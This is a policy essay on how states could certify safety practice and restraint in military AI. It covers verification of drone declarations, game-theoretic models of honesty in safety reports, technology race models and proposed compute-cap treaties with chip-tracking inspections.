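# Certifying the safety of military AI and certifying limits on it

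## Safety practice and restraint as things a state can certify

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in systems ranging from decision aids for staff officers to drones that find their own targets. Other states, including rivals, want some assurance about those systems. One way to provide it is certification, a formal statement by the state or an outside body that the state's programme meets a stated condition. For example, a state might certify that every autonomous drone it fields has passed a stated test programme and that operators can recall the drone after launch. It might also certify that it fields no drone able to choose its own targets.

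The declaration about trials and recall concerns safety practice, meaning testing, control and accident prevention that does not by itself limit what a state may build or field. A state could sign it honestly and still own the most capable drone fleet in the world. The declaration about targets concerns restraint, a limit the state accepts on the capabilities it builds or fields, or on how it uses them. This declaration limits capability, because the state does without the machine. A limit on use would let the state keep a drone with targeting software on board, as long as it left the software switched off or kept the drone out of certain places. An operator can break a limit on use in seconds, while breaking a limit on capability normally takes longer. Software narrows this gap, because an update may allow a drone that waits for orders to act without them.

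Diplomats have long made a similar distinction between arms control and confidence-building measures. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses "arms control" for agreements to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons or features of weapons. Confidence-building measures are voluntary exchanges of information or contact meant to reduce suspicion and accidental conflict between states, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963. Reports about testing fit this second category. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because the usual list of confidence-building measures also includes limits on military readiness and operations, which are a form of restraint.

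### A test for sorting rules

Proposals often mix safety practice with restraint, so it helps to classify each rule separately. A rule is restraint if a state that complied fully would have to give up something it could otherwise build or do.

Whether a state has given something up depends on the ability and its use, not on the particular machine. A state that grounds a drone for failing its trials may repair it and field it next year with every ability it had before, but no repair would allow it to field a target-choosing drone under a ban on such drones. The state still loses time to testing. CNAS accepts that thorough trials lengthen development, and that armed forces may weigh the delay differently once a war has begun.

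A duty to report failures is the easiest rule to classify. It is safety practice because it leaves the state's arsenal and orders unchanged, though the state loses some secrecy and perhaps some reputation.

A mandatory off-switch is harder to classify. For a ground robot within radio range, it is safety practice too. But armed forces want autonomy partly so that a drone can carry on after it loses contact with its controllers, and, as CNAS points out, nobody can recall a drone without a working link. A rule that the switch must work at all times is therefore restraint, because the state has to give up drones that fly on through jamming. The state gives up nothing if the switch only has to work while the link holds. The imagined declaration about recall could be read either way, so two governments could disagree in good faith about what it promised.

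A rule that a human must approve each strike is a limit on use. The state may own a drone that could attack on its own, but it may not let the drone do so.

A cap on training compute, the amount of calculation used to create an AI model, is a limit on capability. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes such limits for military systems alone. The proposal rests on a hypothesis, which still needs research, that compute tracks specific risks more closely in military applications than in AI generally. A compute threshold can be used for either safety practice or restraint, depending on what the rule requires above it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests a threshold of, for example, 10^24 operations, above which a developer needs a licence and an evaluation of the model's risks. This works as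 safety practice, at least while the regulator does grant licences, because a developer who satisfies the regulator may go ahead. A ban on models above the same threshold would be restraint.

### Who certifies, and on what evidence

The state itself holds the best evidence, in its trial records, source code and failure logs. But it lacks credibility, because its audience knows it may have reasons to report falsehoods or leave out required information. Hans Blix, when he directed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, compared its work to an elevator company's regular inspections. He remarked that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the elevator might not have the same credibility.

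Outsiders who want more than a state's own declaration need verification, in which other parties use their own evidence to check whether the declaration is true. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) takes his standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence. By that standard, verification is effective if one side can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit, though it need not catch every violation. Mittelsteadt adds that even a weaker method can help if it makes a potential violator unsure whether it would be caught.

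Other states rely on evidence they can gather from outside. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering because the Soviet Union objected to inspectors on its soil. Those methods work better for missile silos than for software. A navy can watch how a rival's drone boat behaves near its ships, and CNAS bases a proposal for "rules of the road" on such behaviour because it is visible even when code is not. But the navy cannot see whether the boat passed its trials, or whether a person or a program chose its target.

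An international body depends on its members for access and information. After the Gulf War exposed clandestine nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider material from national intelligence services. Mittelsteadt groups the difficulties of inspecting a military drone under complexity, invisibility and secrecy. Even the engineers who built a machine-learning system may be unable to interpret what it has learned, an AI program leaves no outward sign on the machine that runs it, and states guard their algorithms closely. He proposes that inspectors examine only the subsystem that releases the weapon and trace where its commands can come from. If a command can come from a part of the drone that the state keeps closed, inspectors would assume that an AI could have sent it. If every command traces back to a human source, the drone complies, and the state does not have to reveal the rest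 of its software.

Mittelsteadt designed this for limits on what AI may control, and he leaves rules about the thoroughness of testing to others. The two drone declarations pose different problems for an inspector. To confirm that a state fields no drones that choose targets, inspectors would have to know about every drone in the fleet, including any the state has not shown them, and return after software updates. To confirm that the drones passed their trials, inspectors would need the trial records, which an enemy would want because they show where the drones fail.

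CNAS suggests that a state could get around the second problem by publishing how its test and evaluation process works (the trials and analysis by which a military judges whether a system works as intended and fails safely) without giving technical detail about any system. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, urging other states to conduct them while keeping its own reviews private. Readers would learn that a test office exists and what procedure it follows, but not whether a given drone passed. CNAS itself describes common testing standards for military AI as neither enforceable nor verifiable. Publication also carries a risk, because a rival that learns from it to test better may field better weapons.

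### Why armed forces stay outside the proposed agencies

Several proposals for governing AI are modeled on the IAEA. OpenAI called for a similar body, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Such an agency could in principle cover military as well as civilian uses, but the designers and diplomats have mostly left the military out. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which governs the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, limits both to "the non-military domain". The General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* covers only military AI, from design to decommissioning.

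Trager and colleagues give three reasons for starting with civilian AI, which they define as all AI except systems built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. First, private firms do most of the leading work; in 2022 US firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Second, governments were already discussing civilian regulation, so an agreement looked feasible. Third, arms control is slow and often fails. They still write that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and that work on military rules should go on in parallel.

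Secrecy causes much of the slowness. An inspector who learns enough to judge a frontier system may also learn how to build one, and historians believe that some states used the IAEA to acquire nuclear technology. The IAEA is also a limited precedent for military inspection. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspectors verify the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, so their remit has never included the nuclear powers' arsenals. Even for civil facilities, the agency took thirteen years from its founding to settle its model inspection agreement.

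Recent diplomacy on military AI supports this pessimism. The newspaper Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in A Coruña, signed a list of 20 principles. One principle was to share information on national oversight arrangements, but only "where consistent with national security". The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 endorsing states, and the United States, China and Russia are not among them. If the leading military powers will not endorse a text with a national-security exception, they are unlikely to open their weapons software to foreign inspectors.

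Privacy International (2026) objects to the exclusion. It wants states to stop using "national security" as a blanket reason to bypass regulation, and to submit military AI to independent oversight. This oversight could be national, as it is in most practical proposals. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, a brief based on remarks at UN talks in Geneva, concedes that intrusive inspection of military AI may not be possible. She asks states to keep testing records and logs of changes, so that they can reconstruct incidents, and to open their national frameworks to voluntary peer review. In peer review, other states examine a state's report through written questions and discussion, without power to inspect or punish. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) goes further and proposes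 a voluntary consortium of states that would coordinate audits and provide a common reference for certifying the safety of AI in defence.

### Certifying the overseer

The fullest design for certified national oversight is the civilian one by Trager and colleagues. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave individual firms to national regulators. It would work in four steps:

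1. The organisation agrees minimum standards with national regulators.
2. Each state writes the standards into law, and its own regulator licenses large models, the firms that train them and big data centres.
3. The organisation examines whether the state has adopted the rules and has the capacity to enforce them, and certifies the state if so.
4. Other certified states refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and may also refuse to export specialised chips to them.

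In a stricter version, a state must put these trade restrictions into its own law before it can obtain a certificate, so that enforcement happens by default.

The model comes from aviation, shipping and the policing of money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each state's system for overseeing its airlines and publishes the results. If the US regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short of the organization's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. The model appeals to states with advanced AI firms because the domestic regulator acts as a "firewall", inspecting the firm's secrets itself while the international auditors mainly examine the regulator.

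A military programme would keep the firewall, but its certificate would lose much of its value. Unlike a civilian regulator, which supervises firms it does not own, a defence ministry's test office supervises its own ministry's weapons, often under the same minister. An outside auditor who sees only the office's rules cannot tell whether it ever stops a programme. Armed forces do not need access to foreign markets in the way airlines do, so the threat of exclusion would affect them mainly through arms exports and imported chips. The threat over chips has already lost part of its force, since the United States restricts China's access to advanced semiconductors whatever China certifies. Military accidents can also be harder for outsiders to discover, because a crashed airliner has passengers and often a foreign destination, while a drone that goes astray on a closed test range may have no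 witnesses outside the programme.

Other states also have a more mixed interest in the safety of military AI than in the safety of aviation. Every country with an airport gains when foreign airlines fly safely. A government may welcome a rival's drone failing in combat, but not one starting a border clash by mistake. CNAS leaves governments to judge whether an adversary's reliable systems or its accident-prone ones are the greater danger. A shared interest in preventing accidental war is therefore narrower than a shared interest in safety, and certification of military safety practice can draw only on the narrower interest.

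### What to look for in the cases

The following nine cases, from nuclear, biological, health and AI policy, test whether states report more honestly on safety practice than on restraint, and whether a shared interest in avoiding accidents is the reason. In each case, it matters whom an accident harms, what the state reports and who checks the report. The argument from shared interest requires that an accident harm neighbours or rivals as well as the state that had it. A state may report a procedure, a result or a stockpile, and it can describe a procedure truthfully while its results are poor. Inspectors with access may check the report, other states may ask written questions, or nobody may check it.

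How to interpret the last fact, what the state misreported, depends on the one before it. A clean record is weak evidence of honesty if nobody checked, and a long list of known falsehoods may partly reflect how hard inspectors looked once they had access.

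## The argument that safety reports give states no reason to lie

The expectation that rivals will report honestly on safety rests on their shared interest in avoiding accidents. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. An accident in either state harms both.
2. Each state therefore wants both to be safe.
3. A safe state gives up no advantage over its rival.
4. So a state gains nothing by lying about its safety.

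Accidents here include loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' instructions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. The argument treats each state as a single actor, so it does not cover officials and contractors who overstate safety to protect their reputations.

### An accident in either state harms both

A cyber, nuclear or biological calamity that began with an AI system would spread across borders. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) concludes that everyone has an interest in reducing such risks. Older technologies provide precedents, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a game-theoretic study of races for risky technologies, recounts some of them. Pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and criminals stole and used cyberweapons built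 by the US government. An AI system that analyses intelligence data might wrongly predict an imminent attack and recommend striking first.

Many accidents, however, harm only the country that has them. When the US military moved quickly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. A drone that crashes on its own test range likewise does no harm to an adversary.

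A defender of the argument can reply that it only has to hold for accidents that affect other countries, such as a mistaken launch or a stolen cyberweapon. On that reading, a state may have good reason to be honest with rivals about who can order a launch, but much less reason to tell them how often its drones crash.

### Each state wants both to be safe

In a crisis, a government with weaker forces may want its rival to believe that events could slip out of control, because the rival might then back down. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the United States, Russia and China as increasingly reliant on nuclear brinkmanship. A state that relies on brinkmanship has a motive to make its controls look worse than they are, or to keep others uncertain about how good they are.

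This motive is hard to document, and it has limits. Threats can lose their effect. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* observes that North Korean nuclear threats no longer hold the attention of Western publics. A government can also raise the apparent danger by putting its forces on alert, a step it can reverse. Advertising a machine it cannot control may provoke the attack it fears. A state engaged in brinkmanship therefore seems more likely to stay silent about safety than to produce an elaborate false report. Still, an audience that looks only for exaggerated claims of safety would miss a state that understated how safe its systems were.

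### A safe state gives up no advantage

This step is the weakest, because safety often takes time or money, or reduces readiness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that countries may have to choose between advancing their AI capabilities and adopting safety measures that slow development, particularly if they think others are not adopting them.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the point in a formula, in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a positive number that measures how intense the rivalry is. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a state that slows down alone becomes less secure, so both states cut safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for accidents, so it describes governments that care only about relative power. A government that also feared a disaster would have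 some reason to keep safety above the minimum.

President Eisenhower feared that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war, but he accepted the risk. He gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded NATO countries, so that they could act even if they lost contact with him. Because he kept the decision secret, Stafford and his co-authors infer that he wanted to improve the odds of winning a war, not to deter one. An American report on nuclear safety that left out this decision would have misled Soviet readers on the point that mattered most to them.

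Safety and performance do sometimes go together. A missile that goes where its operator sends it is both safer and more useful than one that strays. There is also a case that states overrate what they gain by cutting corners. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race to build AI as able as the most competent humans would raise catastrophic risks even for the likely winner, and that the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. If they are right, safety costs a state less than its generals may think. That doesn't make the cost zero, and whether lying pays depends on its size. (Whether control of advanced AI would also require a limit on its capability is a separate question.)

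### What a false claim is worth

Suppose that two states each run a 4% risk of an accident every year, and that an accident in either costs each of them 100. A state can cut its own risk to 1% through safety effort, which costs it 5 and its rival nothing. The reduction of three percentage points is worth 3 a year to each state.

The table gives each state's yearly payoff relative to a world in which neither state makes the effort. Each cell lists state A's payoff first, then state B's.

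| | B makes the effort | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A makes the effort | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| A does not, whatever it claims | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each state wants the other to be safe, because it gains 3 from the other's effort and gives up nothing. But the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both are better off if both make the effort, yet each gains 2 by skipping its own, whatever the other does.

The false claim gets a state the payoff of 3 only if the rival keeps making the effort. In a single year the claim would achieve nothing, because the rival does better by skipping the effort, whatever it believes. But if the two have agreed that each will make the effort for as long as it believes the other does, a liar gets 3 a year instead of 1 until its rival finds out. If discovery ends the agreement for good, and each state values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's, honesty is the better choice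 only when the yearly chance of discovery is above roughly 11%. Accidents alone would not expose the liar often enough, because a state that makes no effort has one every 25 years on average, and an honest state can have one too.

Now suppose the effort lowers a state's payoff by 2. If both states make the effort, each gets 4. If only one does, it gets 1 and its rival gets 3. If neither does, each gets 0. Each state does better by making the effort whatever its rival does, so neither has a reason to fake it.

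A state gains from making the effort only if it costs less than 3, which is what the effort is worth to that state. If the effort costs between 3 and 6, the two states together gain from it, but each has a motive to cheat. Above 6, they lose from it even jointly. A state can therefore want its rival to be safe without being willing to make the effort itself. At a cost of 5, for example, it gains 3 from its rival's effort and loses 2 from its own.

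The example also shows that a self-interested state has no reason to prevent an accident merely because it would harm a neighbour. If an accident did harm of 200 to the state that had it and 100 to its rival, the effort to prevent it would be worth 6 to the first state, more than the 5 it would give up. That state would make the effort willingly, but because of the harm to itself. Shared harm explains why states care about each other's reports, but it is not enough to make the reports true.

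One remedy is for a state to give its rival a technique that cuts the cost of safety from 5 to 2, which would remove the rival's motive to lie without any inspectors. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a related bargain in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. They find that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

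### Why a secret breach of restraint can pay more

A state that lies about safety saves the cost of the safety effort but keeps a more dangerous programme on its own soil. In the example, it saves 5 and loses 3. Its gain from lying can never exceed the cost of the effort.

A state that secretly breaks a weapons limit gains weapons that its rival, still complying, doesn't have. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model the temptation to cheat as the chance that a secret programme succeeds, times the gain from being newly armed compared with being caught and punished, minus the cost of the programme. The temptation grows when a state can arm quickly and when the new weapons would matter a lot. They point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance more when nobody else has any.

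The argument is still partly right, because other things equal, a state has less to gain from lying about safety than from hiding a breach of restraint. The difference is smaller when lying saves time. If a false certificate lets a state skip a year of trials and field a drone swarm before its rival does, the lie also gives it a military advantage.

### How evidence of safety can expose weakness

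One way to deter lying is to check the reports, but checking creates what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. In any deal between rivals, monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating likely to be detected, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow.

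In Coe and Vaynman's model, the trade-off blocks agreement. If openness put neither state at a military disadvantage, the two could always reach a deal, even with imperfect monitoring and a strong temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman then look for the trade-off in history. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weak, while Britain resisted them for fear that they would reveal weaknesses in its own forces. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

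The same fear applies to evidence about safety, such as trial records. Coe and Vaynman note that even a voluntary report can let readers infer things the state did not mean to disclose. They expect the trade-off to be worst where other secrets are close to what is being inspected, as at military bases and weapons factories. Military test ranges also have other secrets close by.

This gives a state a motive to leave things out of its report even when safety takes little effort. In the example where the effort costs 2, the state makes the effort and has no reason to fake it, but it may still omit the trial in which jamming sent half the drones off course, because a rival could use that fact in a war. To outsiders, this omission would look the same as one that hid neglect.

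Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the trade-off to AI and argues that it can reinforce itself. A state that fears espionage restricts the data it hands over. This leaves doubt about its compliance, which sceptics in the other state use to demand more access, and the fear of espionage grows. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that can detect a violation in records can also extract secrets from them, including from records that a rival has stored for years. Daley discusses limits on large AI training runs, but the same cycle could arise with accident logs.

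Cryptography might ease the trade-off. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement true without revealing anything else. A state might prove that an AI system met an agreed safety standard while keeping everything else about the system secret. They concede that the method still takes too much computing power for all but narrow uses with AI. It also would not show whether the agreed standard measured the right thing. Daley adds that verification cannot create a mutual interest in restraint where none exists. Similarly, proving that a drone passed its trials would not give a government a new reason to pay for them.

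### When honest reports show only that little was asked

Even if states report truthfully and keep their promises on safety, their record may make the agreement look more effective than it is. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made this objection to what they call the managerial school, a group of scholars who had found that states generally comply with treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. The managerialists attributed most breaches to unclear wording, lack of capacity or social and economic upheaval, and recommended help and transparency as remedies.

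Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but reject the lesson drawn from it. States choose which treaties to sign, so they can comply easily by signing undemanding ones, just as a school orchestra that hardly rehearses can avoid mistakes by playing easy pieces. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties usually bring a stronger temptation to cheat. In their illustration, two states start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain one that cuts them by more than about 37%.

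The history of arms control cited for this argument mostly fits it. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels and let submarine missiles increase. Its unratified successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and states broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%.

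Coe and Vaynman also disagree with Downs and colleagues about the naval case. Coe and Vaynman count interwar limits on large warships as a success because spies could reliably verify them, but Downs and colleagues cite a historian who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Both may be partly right, since a spy can count the ships in a dockyard more easily than determine their tonnage. Similarly, a certificate that a state runs a test office is easier to check than a certificate that the tests are thorough.

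The payoff example illustrates the objection that the reports most likely to be honest are often the ones that change least. If the effort has a cost of 2, both states would make it without an agreement, so their truthful reports would not be evidence of what the agreement achieved. If the cost is 5, an agreement would benefit both states, but each would have a reason to break it and lie.

Downs and colleagues admit that the treaties at the end of the Cold War cut missiles and conventional forces deeply with little provision for enforcement. They doubt how much this proves, because the Soviet system that would have built those weapons was disappearing. They also concede that their argument loses its force if most problems between states are coordination games, in which nobody gains by departing from a common rule. Some safety rules may be like that. If two navies agree on a radio signal for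 a drone boat that has lost its link, neither gains by using a different one, and the rule is useful even though following it requires almost no sacrifice.

### Races in which both sides fear a disaster

Formal models of technology races include both the fear of a common disaster and the wish to win. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is the level of enmity, from 0 to 1.

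If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. More teams and more enmity mean less safety. The table shows the risk of disaster that the formulas give for two teams when μ is 1.

| What the teams know about capability | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own only | 67% | 56% |
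| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on safety. But this knowledge is about capability, which a safety report need not reveal. A report that did reveal it could make the race more dangerous even if the report were entirely true. The model also assumes that safety slows a team down, because it subtracts safety from the team's score. It shows what follows if safety and speed conflict, but it is not evidence that they do.

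*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a dangerous military technology and reaches a more favorable result about openness. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and compete less, while others find that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, races are safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, except where a small lead brings a large chance of victory.

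The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is closest to the argument about reports, because it assumes that both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster. Two states gain knowledge of a technology over time. In each period, either state may wait, deploy a cautious version or deploy the most capable version it can build. The most capable version is more likely than the cautious one to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and between 0 and -1 if it loses, depending on enmity. A disaster gives both states a payoff of -1.

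Even so, the states often take the risk. A state that is behind but still has a fair chance will cut corners if enmity is high, and the danger can fall once it catches up, because it can then compete with a version it understands better. Safer technology sometimes increases the danger, although lower enmity never does. In one low-enmity calculation, both states always deploy their most capable version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, whereas above about 20% neither deploys anything while one state is ahead. Research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to deploy. This complicates the remedy of making safety easier for a rival to achieve, particularly between states that are not bitter enemies. Stafford and colleagues look only at the least dangerous equilibrium in each situation, so the danger between real rivals might be greater.

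These results also hold when the harm falls mainly on the state that deployed the technology rather than on everyone, and there is some experimental evidence for a similar pattern. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game by Domingos and Han in which unsafe work moves a company forward 1.5 steps a round and safe work moves it 1. Unsafe work also earns more in every round, whatever the other company does, and its only drawback is a growing risk to the company that chose it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players in such a race could keep choosing unsafe development despite a substantial risk to themselves, because their choices depended on their position and on what their rivals had done. The players were individuals in a simple game, and this part of the analysis was exploratory, so the finding is only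 suggestive about governments.

Restraint can hold in a long race if the danger is great enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed. Greater danger, faster progress in safety and more patience all favour restraint, in part because a firm that pauses alone can count on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), summarising work by Fudenberg and Koh on a similar two-firm race, adds that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. A state that wanted to slow down together with its rival would therefore have a reason to show how far its programme had got, and the rival would have to decide whether to believe it.

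## Proposals to certify limits on military AI

Three recent proposals for limiting AI differ in whom they would limit. One would limit only armed forces. Another would bind every developer in the United States, China and the states that join them. The third would have the United States limit itself without a treaty. Under each proposal, a state would make a promise that its rivals have reason to doubt, so the proposals depend heavily on what evidence those rivals could get.

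### A compute cap for armed forces only

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* proposes a cap on training compute that would apply only to military AI. This might avoid most of the objections to general caps, which concern innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness. States would report the compute their military projects use. They would also agree on which parts of a system inspectors may see, such as its code, training data, logs or weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

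The paper counts as military any AI that armed forces develop, operate or use. A cap would therefore also stop an army from using a large model trained by a private company. This rule would be the easiest to cheat on, because a state could let a company train the model openly for civilian customers, then copy it onto military computers in a crisis. The army would gain a better planning or targeting system than its rival had, at almost no extra cost. Other states might know that the company owned a huge data centre, but they could not see whether the army was running a copy of the model.

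A cap could also miss the weapons that worry people most. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. For example, software that recognises tanks from a drone's camera might stay far below any cap.

Besides the untested link between compute and military risk, the paper on arms control acknowledges that nobody has agreed on formal definitions of the capabilities to prohibit, and that no method can verify whether an advanced model would escalate a conflict. Nuclear inspectors had an easier task because they could use a measurement that has no equivalent for AI. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same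 from outside.

### A US–Chinese cap on all large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the text of a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their aim is to prevent AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty isn't written for weapons, but it would cover armed forces, because each state would promise to keep both itself and everyone on its territory within these limits:

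- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the state must first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption, for example for medical technology.

States would also have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' locations and, where possible, serial numbers, and states would update it every 90 days. The number 16 comes from the training limits. A group that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24.

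A violator would keep improving its models while its rivals' models stayed the same, but a small violation would gain it little. The cap is slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, and states could keep using the 50 to 100 larger models that existed in mid-2025. A violator would probably have to use many times the permitted compute to get clearly ahead of those models.

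Better algorithms would make the cap less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take only 10^22, the level at which monitoring starts. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research. States would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This seems feasible partly because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. But a new algorithm can fit in a notebook, so the rules on research look harder to verify than the rules on chips.

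The paper acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, and that inspections might leak secrets. It also describes showing that no state is running a secret project on undeclared chips as a significant challenge, because a government could sabotage its own search for those chips.

### How outsiders would check a compute cap

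Baker and colleagues break verification into four tasks. Outsiders must establish that:

1. declared computing work really took place as described;
2. that work followed the rules;
3. the declared chips did no other large-scale work;
4. no large collection of undeclared chips exists.

Inspectors first visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can move the chips unnoticed. They can then attach devices that record the data passing between chips, or sensors that record power use. To check a declared training run, they repeat part of it in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. Finally, they add up the hours of use accounted for on each chip to see whether the remaining hours would be enough for a banned run.

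*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simpler check that requires no access to code. Inspectors would restrict the data connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little for the groups to train a large model together.

Baker and colleagues arrange such methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the network, and physical sensors. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle cover all four tasks, but a cheat will look for the weakest point. If inspectors had a 90% chance of spotting a false record but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, the cheat would build a hidden site, and the whole system would be about 30%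 effective.

Suppose a defence ministry hides 5,000 H100s in a hangar at an air base. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, these chips could perform 10^24 operations in less than two and a half days and 10^26 in just under eight months.

The taps and sensors would detect nothing in the ministry's hidden data centre, because inspectors can attach them only to chips they know about. They would still have been useful, because without them the ministry could have trained its model in a registered data centre and would not have needed to hide one. Chips that report their own location would help only if the ministry could not get chips without that feature.

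The inventory might expose the hangar, depending on where the chips came from. If the ministry took them from a registered site, the next count there would show them missing. If it bought them after the treaty began, factory records would show chips that never reached a registered site. Chips bought earlier would be harder to trace, and chips from a secret factory might leave no record. Scher and Thiergart nonetheless prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers may become able to spread one training run over many small sites.

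Intelligence agencies might find the hangar itself. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s from evidence such as its size and power use, but are unsure about one with 1,000. The hangar falls between the two, and an air base gives the ministry an excuse for guards and heavy power lines.

A single technician who installs or runs the chips could reveal everything, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowing as unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Rivals' best chance of catching the ministry is therefore a gap in the chip records, a tip from an insider or a successful intelligence operation. They would have several months to detect the large run.

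### How long the system would take to build

Some checks could start at once, while others depend on technology that engineers have yet to build. The estimates below assume serious political support.

| Method | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips at known sites | Could begin immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Locating the large data centres | Days or weeks | Scher and colleagues |
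| One type of secure device added beside existing chips | Less than two years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart |
| Chips with built-in controls that resist tampering by states | Two to five years to develop, then one to two years to refit existing chips | Scher and colleagues |

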